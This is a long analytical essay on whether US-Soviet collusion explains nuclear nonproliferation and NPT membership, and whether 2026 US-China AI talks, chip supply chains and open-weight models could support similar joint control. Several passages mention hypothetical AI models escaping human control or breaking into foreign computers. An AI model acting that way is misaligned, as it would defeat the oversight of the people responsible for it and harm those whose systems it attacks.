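Because the superpowers competed to supply its nuclear program, India obtained better technology, finance and conditions than it could have got from a single seller. In 1955, while the United States was arranging to supply India with a research reactor, Homi Bhabha, the head of India's nuclear program, accepted an invitation to Moscow. Indian officials later told the Americans about the attractive terms the Soviets could offer. Each superpower wanted to make the sale partly because it feared the other would not do enough to prevent an Indian bomb.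 With a Canadian reactor and American help on reprocessing, India had its first plutonium in 1964.

American pressure was weak in this case because Moscow offered an alternative. Collusion would solve this problem, and Gheorghe thinks the superpowers largely did so through the suppliers' group, which France and West Germany joined under pressure from both.

The pace of proliferation fits her periods. A new nuclear state appeared about every four years up to 1974 and every eight years from then until 1990. From 1991 to 2014 there was only one, North Korea. But with only ten cases, many other explanations, including Miller's, would fit the same decline.

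### Why oppose every new nuclear state?

Washington could have applied pressure selectively, stopping its enemies from getting the bomb while allowing a few trusted allies to have one. Miller argues that it didn't because it feared a chain reaction. In 1963 American intelligence thought a Chinese test probably would not lead India to start a weapons program. After China tested in 1964, analysts put the chances that India would start one at better than even.

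Andrew Coe, who helped develop the collusion theory, finds this explanation inadequate. In Saunders and colleagues' collection, he points out that by Miller's account the United States stopped most other countries from getting nuclear weapons even after six had them. If so, the chain reaction was fairly weak, and Washington could have allowed a few exceptions and stopped the rest. Coe thinks the missing factor is Moscow. If Washington let its friends get nuclear weapons, Moscow would let its own friends do the same, and both would lose influence without gaining much advantage. Kennedy worried, for instance, that Israel's reactor might lead Egypt to ask the Soviets for help with nuclear weapons. The Gilpatric Committee also recognized that American policy would need Soviet cooperation to work.

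In his reply, Miller concentrates on whether the French or the Chinese test changed American policy, and largely leaves this argument unanswered. He could say that officials acted on their fears, even if they exaggerated the danger. But the worry about Egypt is hard to fit into a theory in which Soviet behaviour doesn't matter.

### Where the predictions differ

| | American pressure alone | Collusion | What happened |
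|---|---|---|---|
| **Soviet clients** | Does not explain their restraint | Moscow restrains them | Few sought a bomb, but Soviet controls began before the deal |
| **American clients under pressure** | Moscow cannot offer them much | Moscow could help but holds back | Moscow rarely had a real opening |
| **Washington looks away** | The program goes ahead | Moscow stops restraining its own clients | The program went ahead, and Moscow mostly kept restraining its own |
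| **The Soviet Union disappears** | Pressure still works | Pressure gets easier, with no rival patron | One new nuclear state from 1991 to 2014 |

Soviet clients are the clearest problem for the view that American pressure alone explains the record. By Lanoszka's count, five of America's fourteen NATO allies had at least considered nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only one of the seven Warsaw Pact members, Romania, had. American sanctions could hardly have deterred East Germany or Bulgaria. That they held back shows that Soviet policy mattered, but not that Moscow was acting in return for American restraint.

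American clients provide a weaker test because few of them could have turned to Moscow. A country that both superpowers were trying to win over would be a better test. India was such a country in the 1950s, but under either theory the superpowers were not yet working together then.

The cases in which Washington tolerated a nuclear weapons programme slightly favour the view that American pressure alone explains the record, since Moscow didn't retaliate by helping its own clients get the bomb. But a looser understanding between the superpowers, with each mostly pursuing its own interests, could have survived those cases.

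The Soviet collapse fits both theories. The United States remained strong enough to press other countries, and they had lost the only other superpower that might have protected them. In 1991 Washington also got the suppliers' group to ban sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants, which it had not managed while the Cold War lasted. (The effect on membership of the NPT belongs with the timing of accessions.)

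The return of strong rivals to the United States is a better test of whether American pressure was enough than the Soviet Union's disappearance. Anderson and colleagues argue that this pressure works only when a country can't get what it needs from another great power. In 2014 Vietnam gave Washington only a non-binding statement that it would forgo uranium enrichment, because Japan and Russia were willing to sell it reactors with fewer conditions. Iran sold more oil to China in 2022, under American sanctions, than it had in 2017 without them. Anderson and colleagues also blame political polarization in the United States and the country's declining legitimacy, so rival powers are only part of their explanation. But both cases support the collusion theory's basic claim that a threat from one great power loses much of its force when another is willing to help the target.

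## Does the timing of NPT accessions fit the theory?

The dates when states joined the NPT are another way to compare these explanations. If joint pressure from Washington and Moscow brought states in, membership should have grown fastest when the two governments were cooperating closely. If American pressure alone was enough, it should have grown fastest when the United States was strongest and cared most about the treaty. If states simply liked the terms, most should have joined soon after the treaty opened, and the rest when their circumstances changed.

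Well over 100 states joined the NPT within about twelve years of 1968, according to *A subtle call to greatness* (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, 2025). Only 28 more joined between 1980 and 1989, but another 51 joined in the 1990s, mostly before mid-1995. Cuba joined in 2002, leaving India, Israel and Pakistan as the only long-standing holdouts.

The first wave fits the mixed form of the theory better than the strong form, because far fewer than a hundred governments ever wanted a bomb and there is no evidence that the superpowers pressed more than a fraction of the early members. But it fits the grand bargain explanation just as well. The later dates are more informative, because many of the states that held out longest had some reason to. Cuba's date is hard to explain by collusion, since Cuba was one of Moscow's closest clients but did not join until eleven years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

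### The rate of ratification

Counts of new members can mislead because the number of states still outside the treaty keeps changing. Verdier accounts for this with survival analysis, a statistical method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. He uses it to study how long countries took to ratify the treaty. His fullest sample excludes the five nuclear-weapon states and has 157 countries, of which 151 ratified.

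The method estimates a hazard rate, which is roughly the chance that a country still outside the treaty will ratify it in a given year. If 40 countries are outside in January and 4 ratify by December, that year's rate is 10 percent. Verdier estimates how much each characteristic of a country or period raises or lowers this rate when the other characteristics he measured stay the same. The table applies his main estimates to an invented starting rate of 10 percent.

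| | Change in the rate | Chance of ratifying in a year | Chance of ratifying within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | | 10% | 65% |
| **Superpower guarantee** | +71% | 17% | 85% |
| **Enduring rivalry** | −41% | 6% | 46% |
| **The years 1991–2002** | +131% | 23% | 93% |
| **The years 1977–1991** | −50% | 5% | 40% |

An enduring rivalry means at least six military disputes with the same country within twenty years. Ratification rates were also 35 percent lower for countries one standard deviation above the average income, and 23 percent lower for countries one standard deviation above the average population. These results support Verdier's predictions that states stay out longer if they have bitter rivals or can easily afford a bomb.

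Neighbours seem to have mattered too. Verdier estimates that a country whose neighbours had all ratified joined at a rate about 50 percent higher than one whose neighbours had all stayed out, although the result is only weakly significant. We would expect this of the willing majority under the mixed form. The total number of members had no noticeable effect, so there is little sign that states joined just to conform.

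### Protection or leverage?

The 71 percent figure may reflect reassurance as well as superpower pressure, because a guarantee both reassures a government and gives its protector leverage. Verdier's measure can't separate the two effects. It also pools American and Soviet guarantees, so it can't show whether Soviet influence on allies added anything to American influence.

American aid is a cleaner measure of leverage than a defense commitment, because Washington can cut aid off and aid does much less to protect the country receiving it. If pressure explained most adherence, as the strong form of the theory holds, countries that depended on American money should have joined noticeably faster. But an increase of one standard deviation in aid per person raised the rate of ratification by only 4 percent, and that effect appeared only after Verdier dropped his measure of democracy from the model.

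Latin America is a bigger problem for the strong form. Many countries there belonged to the Rio Pact, a 1947 defence treaty with the United States, and membership lowered the rate of ratification by 57 percent. If Verdier also counts the pact as a superpower guarantee, as he seems to, its members ratified at a rate about 26 percent lower than countries with no guarantee. His only explanation is the region's "love-hate relation" with Washington. Perhaps some Latin American governments felt less need for the NPT because they had their own treaty creating a nuclear-free zone.

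### The slow years

The slowdown in accessions between 1977 and 1991 is hard to explain by collusion, because American and Soviet officials were consulting on nonproliferation for most of that time. Verdier blames a split among Western suppliers. The United States, Canada and Australia had a near-monopoly on uranium, while France, West Germany, Switzerland and Belgium were willing to build enrichment and reprocessing plants. The suppliers' group stopped meeting and let its list of controlled exports go out of date, and IAEA inspections remained weak. States therefore had less to lose by staying out of the treaty.

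If Verdier is right, agreement between the superpowers was not enough once other countries could sell nuclear technology. He makes two conflicting predictions about what happens when sanctions become costlier. The slowdown in accessions fits the prediction that more states stay outside the treaty, since he finds that the superpowers did not make up for weaker controls with more bilateral diplomacy.

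Part of the slowdown may simply reflect eager countries joining first and leaving mostly reluctant ones outside. If 80 eager countries each had a 30 percent chance of joining every year, and 20 reluctant ones had a 3 percent chance, about 25 of the 100 would join in the first year. After ten years, only about two eager countries and fifteen reluctant ones would still be outside, and the annual rate of joining among them would be below 7 percent, even if no government had changed its mind and nobody had relaxed any pressure. Verdier adjusts for some differences between countries, such as wealth and rivalry, but he can't adjust for reluctance he didn't measure.

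This can't explain why the rate rose again in the 1990s, when the countries still outside should have been the most reluctant. Either those countries or the pressure on them must have changed. But the slowdown and the revival are not fully independent findings, because Verdier estimated them in two versions of his model that each compare one period with all the other years. Fast accession in the 1990s therefore makes the earlier period look slower.

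### Who joined in the 1990s

Some of the revival came from new countries. All fourteen former Soviet republics other than Russia had joined by early 1995, and so had several states from the former Yugoslavia. Craig and colleagues think their speed shows how important the treaty had become. But the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia had both been members, so these accessions aren't evidence that holdouts changed their minds. American officials also encouraged small Pacific states to join in time to vote on the treaty's extension in 1995. The US Department of Energy paid for a representative of Palau to attend, although nobody was worried that Palau would build a bomb.

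The more important newcomers had nuclear weapons, had inherited them or had once seemed interested in building them.

| | Joined | What seems to have moved it |
|---|---|---|
| **South Africa** | 1991 | The end of the war in Angola, the approaching end of apartheid, American diplomacy |
| **China** | 1992 | A wish to reassure other countries, American sanctions, the prospect of nuclear trade |
| **France** | 1992 | Staying out no longer worked as a symbol of independence |
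| **Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine** | 1993–1994 | American money and mediation, Russian cooperation, a need for recognition |
| **Argentina, Chile** | 1995 | American pressure and better relations with neighbours |
| **Brazil** | 1998 | International pressure and hopes of a closer relationship with Washington |

Verdier gives two different accounts of these accessions. In one passage he writes that the new members of the 1990s, including South Africa, Argentina, Brazil and Chile, received no incentives beyond those stated or implied in the treaty, with the possible exception of some former Soviet republics. Elsewhere he credits American diplomacy with an important role in South Africa and treats American mediation and money as decisive in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine.

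The evidence from Argentina is against the first account, which would favour the grand bargain explanation. Julio Carasales, a senior Argentine diplomat, wrote that his country joined partly because of "strong pressure" from the United States. He also mentioned the end of the two blocs and the treaty's growing authority as a norm that the dominant power supported.

### Why the holdouts gave way

Craig and colleagues argue that the Soviet collapse gave Washington a stronger motive and more freedom to enforce nonproliferation. Nuclear weapons were now the main protection a hostile state could have against American military power. Washington also had less reason to excuse useful friends, and the holdouts could no longer threaten to turn to Moscow. American strategy documents reflect the change in priorities. The Reagan administration's National Security Strategy of January 1987 mentioned the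 spread of nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction three times. The Bush administration's shorter version of August 1991 mentioned it 31 times.

A senior Brazilian official similarly described his country's change of policy as a "rapprochement with the order that had won". But American dominance better explains why Argentina and Brazil joined the NPT than why they gave up the option of a bomb. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear plants and agreed to let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material. By the time they joined the NPT, they had already accepted most of what it required.

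Those agreements fit the explanation that countries joined because regional rivalries ended. So does South Africa, which joined after Cuban troops began leaving Angola under a 1988 agreement, and in the same period as several of its neighbours. The explanation also fits India, Pakistan and Israel, which stayed out and still had dangerous conflicts with neighbours. It accounts much less well for France and China. Verdier's figure for 1991–2002 also allows for rivalry, although his measures rely on a long history of disputes and could easily miss a recent reconciliation.

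Democratisation explains less of the timing. Argentina became a democracy in 1983 but didn't join until 1995, while South Africa joined three years before its first fully democratic election. China joined without being a democracy. Verdier finds that a country's own level of democracy had no significant effect on ratification, and that having democratic neighbours made ratification only slightly more likely. New civilian governments may still have helped end the rivalry between Argentina and Brazil.

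In January 1994 the United States, Russia and Ukraine agreed that Ukraine would send its nuclear warheads to Russia. In return, Russia would provide fuel for Ukrainian power stations, and the United States would help pay for it. Ukraine joined the NPT that December, when the United States, Russia and Britain gave it security assurances, which Russia broke in 2014. Neither Washington nor Moscow had offered to help Ukraine keep the weapons. This is close to the collusion explanation, except that the two countries were no longer open rivals and Russia wanted the warheads for itself.

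American dominance and Russian cooperation are hard to separate, because a weak Russia had little chance of protecting a state from American pressure even if it had wanted to. Gibbons sees signs of trouble between the United States and Russia before their break in 2014. In 2012 Russia objected to changes in IAEA safeguards that it had previously supported, even though they would not have applied to Russia.

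The Soviet collapse also had the opposite effect in some places. Verdier thinks the loss of Soviet protection sped up the nuclear programs of North Korea, Iraq and Iran. North Korea fits this well, but Iran is an odd example because it had not been a Soviet client.

### The 1995 extension

The two superpowers together failed to get a permanent treaty in the 1960s. Craig and colleagues conclude that the United States alone got one in 1995, when the members extended the NPT indefinitely by consensus.

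American officials prepared carefully for the conference. Extending the treaty required a majority of all its members, and only 84 of 140 had attended the previous conference in 1990. With the same attendance, supporters would have needed 71 of the 84, or about 85 percent. The officials therefore tried to bring in more countries, and they got the conference moved from Geneva to New York, where more small states had diplomats. This time 174 states took part. Vice President Al Gore led an American delegation of 58 people, up from 25 in 1985.

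Several governments wanted a shorter extension. Indonesia proposed renewable periods of 25 years, and Venezuela wanted only five years. President Clinton sent what the New York Times called "tough messages" to Egypt and Mexico. Just before the conference, Secretary of State Warren Christopher had pointed out that American aid had saved Mexico's economy from collapse. Venezuela's government dropped its opposition, and its ambassador resigned in protest. Washington also maintained that the treaty would continue even if the conference failed to agree, so its opponents had little to gain from a deadlock.

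In return, the other members got a stronger review process, a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and a list of disarmament goals, including a nuclear test ban. Some scholars see this as a real compromise. Others, such as Michal Onderco, give much of the credit to America's network of friendly governments. Canada's ambassador, Christopher Westdal, rejected the idea of a massive power play as "simplistic, unduly cynical, and simply wrong". Craig and colleagues answer that Canada, as a close ally, would hardly have felt the pressure, and that none of the disarmament promises was binding. They seem right about the promises. Governments agreed on the text of a test ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force.

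The comparison with the 1960s is less convincing. Italy and Switzerland had opposed a permanent treaty then but supported one in 1995, so Washington had fewer governments to persuade, and it also had Moscow's support. Craig and colleagues think the display of US–Russian cooperation hid how much of the work Washington did. They may well be right, but the conference shows only what a dominant United States could achieve when Moscow agreed with it. Russia never tested American power by offering the opponents an alternative. Governments that had already given up nuclear weapons also lost much less by extending the treaty than a spoiler would lose by abandoning its program.

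### Did joining change anything?

Many members would have gone without a bomb anyway, so explaining why states joined doesn't show that the treaty restrained them. The political scientist Jeffrey Kaplow argues in *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) that the treaty and its related institutions have been surprisingly successful. In a separate article that year on nuclear weapons programs from 1968 to 2010, he found that members were more likely to pursue a bomb when more violations had occurred recently. He thinks each government complies only as long as others do, and judges their compliance by the treaty's record. This supports the mixed form, although weak enforcement could also cause both the earlier violations and the later ones. In a 2014 article, Kaplow and Robert Brown found that countries that received IAEA help with technology for making or processing nuclear fuel were more likely to seek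 weapons. This gives less support to the grand bargain explanation, because one of the treaty's rewards may have made a bomb easier to build.

The treaty's recent record would worry a government that judged it this way. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document. The final draft included the statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats who were there said the United States insisted on criticizing Iran by name. Iran refused to accept this, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear plants, which were under IAEA safeguards. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the draft forward.

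The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East, and Russia did so in 2022 over wording about a Ukrainian nuclear power plant it had occupied. Viet called the latest failure "disastrous for this regime". The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported in June 2026 that Moscow did not consider it a tragedy. The head of the Russian delegation, Andrei Belousov, pointed to American and Israeli actions in an interview with the newspaper Kommersant. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) finds that members are still divided over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful nuclear technology.

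Failed conferences have not yet led to a wave of withdrawals, and most states' reasons for not building a bomb never depended on a shared conference document. An Iranian withdrawal would be more serious. In late November 2026, the withdrawal bills in Iran's parliament were awaiting a decision by the country's leaders, according to RIA Novosti. Moscow, which made North Korea join in 1985, now has much less reason to help Washington keep Iran in the treaty.

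## Have the United States and China begun to act together on AI?

In September 2026 President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that Iran should keep its promise not to develop nuclear weapons. They have made no such public demand of any country about AI. Since 2024 the two governments have agreed to talk about the technology, to set up a way to warn each other about accidents, and to keep people in charge of some military decisions.

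| | What they agreed on AI | Does it bind anyone? | Whom it restrains | Third states named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lima, November 2024** | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | No | The two powers | None on AI |
| **Beijing, May 2026** | A new round of talks on AI safety | No | Nobody | North Korea, on nuclear weapons |
| **Washington, September 2026** | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | No | Nobody | Iran, on nuclear weapons |
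| **Shenzhen, November 2026** | Humans should take part in military decisions, by the American account | No | The two powers | None on AI |

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and no second round followed that year. But in November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

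This was a political statement with no inspections or other means of checking compliance. It required little change from the United States, which had already promised in its 2022 nuclear policy to keep a human involved. It also covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so an AI system could still interpret the radar and satellite data a president would use to judge whether an attack is under way.

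### Beijing and Washington

When Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the two sides agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credits the summit only with moving AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. The White House's list of results featured farm purchases and a trade committee. It also confirmed that both governments wanted North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons, according to *U.S.-China Fact Sheet* (2026) in the South Korean newspaper Financial News.

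The first exchange on AI seems to have taken place in September, during trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls it candid and constructive. Days later Xi went to Washington for a three-day summit, and the governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed on.

The seventh item in the Chinese version, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), establishes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The American version has the same dialogue and channel but calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The White House said both sides had agreed to use that name, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*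 (Berkowitz, 2026), but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

Berkowitz also points out that nobody has said which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. If a Chinese company lost control of a model that was breaking into foreign computers, the published wording would neither require Beijing to report it nor set a deadline for reporting. The Associated Press report published by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), found no major breakthroughs at the summit, although some experts thought the new working-level contacts were important.

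### Did the dialogue meet in November?

Chinese negotiators apparently left the details for November because they had run out of time, as they told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. Its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* suggests that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if one side fails to report. Setting consequences for failing to report would go well beyond anything in the September texts.

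The date was uncertain from the start. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told him to ask the department responsible (Beijing Daily, 2026).

According to the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a November speech that the United States had begun a new round of AI dialogue with China on Trump's instructions. He said the aim was to protect both countries from AI risks and prevent misunderstandings, and that they were still setting up the direct channel. On 24 November, a photo caption beside an opinion article by Gilad Abiri (2026) in the Chinese business magazine Caixin still listed the next dialogue as due that month. It is unclear whether the two sides held a full session and, if they did, what came of it.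 Abiri proposes that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

### Shenzhen and military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".

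A rule covering any military decision would apply to a drone choosing a single target. If the rule covered only major actions, a person might only have to order the operation, and machines could then choose thousands of targets by themselves. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

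The Chinese accounts don't mention military AI. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua's longer Chinese-language account adds that Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. Xi's general wording is compatible with what Bessent described, but the evidence for a specific military understanding is one American official's account. This is weaker than the evidence for the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons.

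Trump and Xi are due to meet once more in 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expects them to deal with tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce. The G20 includes most of the other large economies, but *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that Washington had cut down the summit's agenda and was treating it mainly as an occasion for the two leaders to meet.

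### Criminals, terrorists and other states

A joint effort to keep dangerous models from criminals and terrorists would be the nearest thing to nonproliferation. The closest public statement came in September, when Xi told Trump, according to a Chinese account cited in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), that the two countries could jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. This would presumably cover criminals and terrorists, but Xi's phrase is unspecific and could equally refer to the American government's use of AI.

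The two governments already cooperate against criminal drug suppliers. According to the September list, their police have jointly solved several cases involving new drugs and the chemicals used to make them, and arrested dozens of suspects in the two countries. China also added export controls on two chemicals used to make fentanyl. Similar cooperation on AI might be useful, but because it would not require either government to coerce a third state, it would be poor evidence of collusion in Coe and Vaynman's sense.

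Another difficulty is that the United States seems to see China as a supplier of dangerous AI. Bessent said that American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. That view makes a joint effort against dangerous suppliers harder to plan than it was during the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow could agree fairly easily that the danger lay in a West German or South African bomb.

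Their record on Iran is not very encouraging either. Around the time of the May summit, the United States sanctioned Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil, and Beijing ordered companies not to comply, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Washington also sanctioned three Chinese firms for satellite images that it said had helped Iran strike American forces. Four months later, the two presidents issued their joint line on Iran's nuclear promise. Beijing may therefore agree with Washington in public about a third state and still protect that state from American pressure.

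### What does each government want?

Chinese officials have been fairly consistent about wanting AI to stay under human control. Xi raised it at both the Washington and Shenzhen summits. The Yuyuan Tantian commentary argues that both governments would need to know at once if a model escaped control, and that nobody can learn how such risks develop without reports of incidents. This seems like real concern, because a government that only wanted good publicity would have little reason to propose deadlines and consequences for itself. But the proposal comes from a commentary, and Beijing hasn't adopted it.

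China has other reasons to talk. According to *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, Beijing used the May summit to gain time and head off new American tariffs and export controls. A dialogue on AI may serve those aims even if it never reduces any risk. Beijing links the talks to developing AI as well as making it safe, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

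At the September summit, Trump opposed new curbs on AI while Xi called for safeguards, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Berkowitz recalls that Trump has described beating China as what matters most in AI. Former American officials gave Chow a different reason for supporting the talks: they let Washington see China's advances and weaknesses. That could justify years of meetings even without an agreement to restrain anyone.

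American policy outside the talks has become stricter. In a memo, also reported by Axios in May, the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further limited Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Udinmwen adds that Washington has strengthened a ban on Chinese companies.

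The United States has also been organizing other countries without China. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, it signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine of them. Asked about it by a reporter, Mao Ning said that AI belonged to all humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive groups around it (China News Service (2026)). Here third states are joining one great power in its competition with the other.

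### Comparison with the years before 1968

Rivalry on this scale doesn't rule out collusion. The United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc throughout the NPT negotiations. In September 1966, Moscow publicly attacked Washington without hinting that the two had just agreed to draft the treaty together. The United States and China could already have a private understanding about other countries' AI that no published account mentions, though there is no evidence of one.

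The incident channel has a clear Cold War precedent. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. The hotline was meant to prevent accidental war between the superpowers and placed no obligations on other countries. A 1971 agreement is closer to what Yuyuan Tantian proposes. It required each side to notify the other immediately of an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war, so both knew what they had to report.

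By the summer of 1963, however, the superpowers had gone much further in dealing with other countries. They were discussing a draft nonproliferation treaty, Washington had sounded out Moscow about China's nuclear program, and in August they signed a binding test ban. The American and Chinese governments have published nothing on AI that resembles any of these. Their dealings look most like the hotline, although the hotline was working within months and its purpose was clear to everyone.

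The United States and China also differ over who should have the technology. By the 1960s Washington had no realistic hope of taking nuclear weapons away from Moscow, so the two could accept each other's arsenals and concentrate on everyone else. Today the United States is using chip controls to try to keep China behind in the same technology that a joint policy would restrict. Bessent believes China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. As long as American officials think they can keep their lead, they have less reason to accept China as a partner in controlling other countries, and China has less reason to help enforce limits that would protect that lead.

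Neither form of the collusion theory can apply until there is a rule for third states to follow. The mixed form also needs a majority willing to accept that rule. Yuyuan Tantian wants more countries to have a voice in the discussion, which might eventually help create such a majority. Trump's opposition to global regulation makes it harder to write the rule.

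## Does AI give two powers the control that nuclear technology gave?

Washington and Beijing would gain little from a rule for other countries that those countries could easily get around. Nuclear weapons need material that only large, specialized plants can make, and in the 1960s this gave the superpowers much of their leverage. AI depends on advanced computer chips in a somewhat similar way, but copying a model is easy, and training an equally good one gets cheaper every year.

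| | Nuclear weapons in the 1960s | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Leading countries** | Two, each able to supply reactors and fuel | Two, with most of the computing power in one of them |
| **Scarce input** | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips, mostly from Taiwan |
| **Copying** | Every bomb needs new material | Anyone can copy a published model |
| **Falling cost** | A bomb always needs kilograms of material | The same ability takes several times less computing each year |
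| **Builders** | Governments | Companies |
| **Income** | A bomb earns nothing | AI earns a lot |

### Two countries, unequally placed

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) credits the United States with 50 of the 95 notable AI models it covers from 2025, China with 30, South Korea with five, and Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong with one each. Many of these models are well behind the best. Other countries have an even smaller share of compute, the computing power used to train and run models. According to *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

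This suits the mixed form of the theory, because very few third states could build a frontier model today, so the two powers would have few to pressure. But the United States and China are much less equal as suppliers than the United States and the Soviet Union were. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the chips, but its chips are weaker on average.

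Epoch AI also expects Huawei, which designs AI chips in China, to produce less than 4 percent as much compute as the American company Nvidia in 2026. So China can't yet supply chips to a country that Washington has refused, as Moscow could with reactors. The situation with chips better fits the view that American pressure alone is enough. Washington needs Beijing's help much more with AI models, because Chinese companies give good ones away.

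### Chips depend on several countries

American control over chips depends on companies in other countries. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes how the work is divided. Nvidia, Google and others design the chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of the advanced ones. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print patterns smaller than a virus onto silicon, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes them. Each AI chip also needs very fast memory to supply its processor with data. Most of this memory comes from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins the memory and the processor in one package.

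Japan's part is less visible. PauseAI's *AI Chip Supply Chain* lists Tokyo Electron and Nikon among the equipment makers. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divide the supply chain into 14 layers and find Japanese companies across a broad range of them, though with fewer products in each.

Any of these governments could in principle hold up a joint policy, as France did in the nuclear suppliers' group, but they all rely on American protection, and the United States and several allies already restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Liu and Turobov also warn that hosting a company's headquarters or factory doesn't necessarily give a government control over the company. Swiss companies, for example, supply nine of the elements on Liu and Turobov's list, but carry out only one of those activities in Switzerland.

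China also has some leverage. According to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, China has about 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors and supplies more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy. But Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

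Together, the United States and China could make it extremely hard for a third state to build its own chip industry, which would need both Western machines and Chinese minerals. So far they have mostly used these advantages against each other. They also disagree about who should govern Taiwan, where most of the chips come from.

### Nobody can recall a published model

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Some developers keep the file on their own computers and let customers send requests to the model over the internet. The developer can cut off a customer's access, which gives it a hold rather like Moscow's over countries that bought its reactor fuel. Remote access of this kind was the most common way to release a notable model in 2025, used for 45 of the 95 in Stanford HAI's count.

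A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up that hold, because anyone can then copy the file, run it and train it further. The best open-weight models are Chinese, but American companies publish them too. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has roughly 120 billion parameters. At about four bits each, they take up some 60 gigabytes and fit on a single H100, an Nvidia chip that cost about $34,000 when it came out. Each delivery of enriched uranium reduces the supplier's stock, and the buyer has to come back for more, whereas a developer can share a model without losing it, and users can keep their copies.

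Chips still limit what people can do with a copied model. One chip can run the model for a few users, but a government that wanted thousands of copies working at once would need a large data centre. Published models also tend to be somewhat older and weaker than the best private ones. Even so, China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a prize essay by the student Charlie Andrade, warns that today's frontier models could later become open. The two governments would have to stop their own companies from publishing dangerous models, since pressing third states after publication would be too late.

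### The same ability takes less computing every year

Governments have often tried to identify powerful models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10²⁶. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models his company had released that year used fewer operations than that. Some of these models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

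Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone can miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers.

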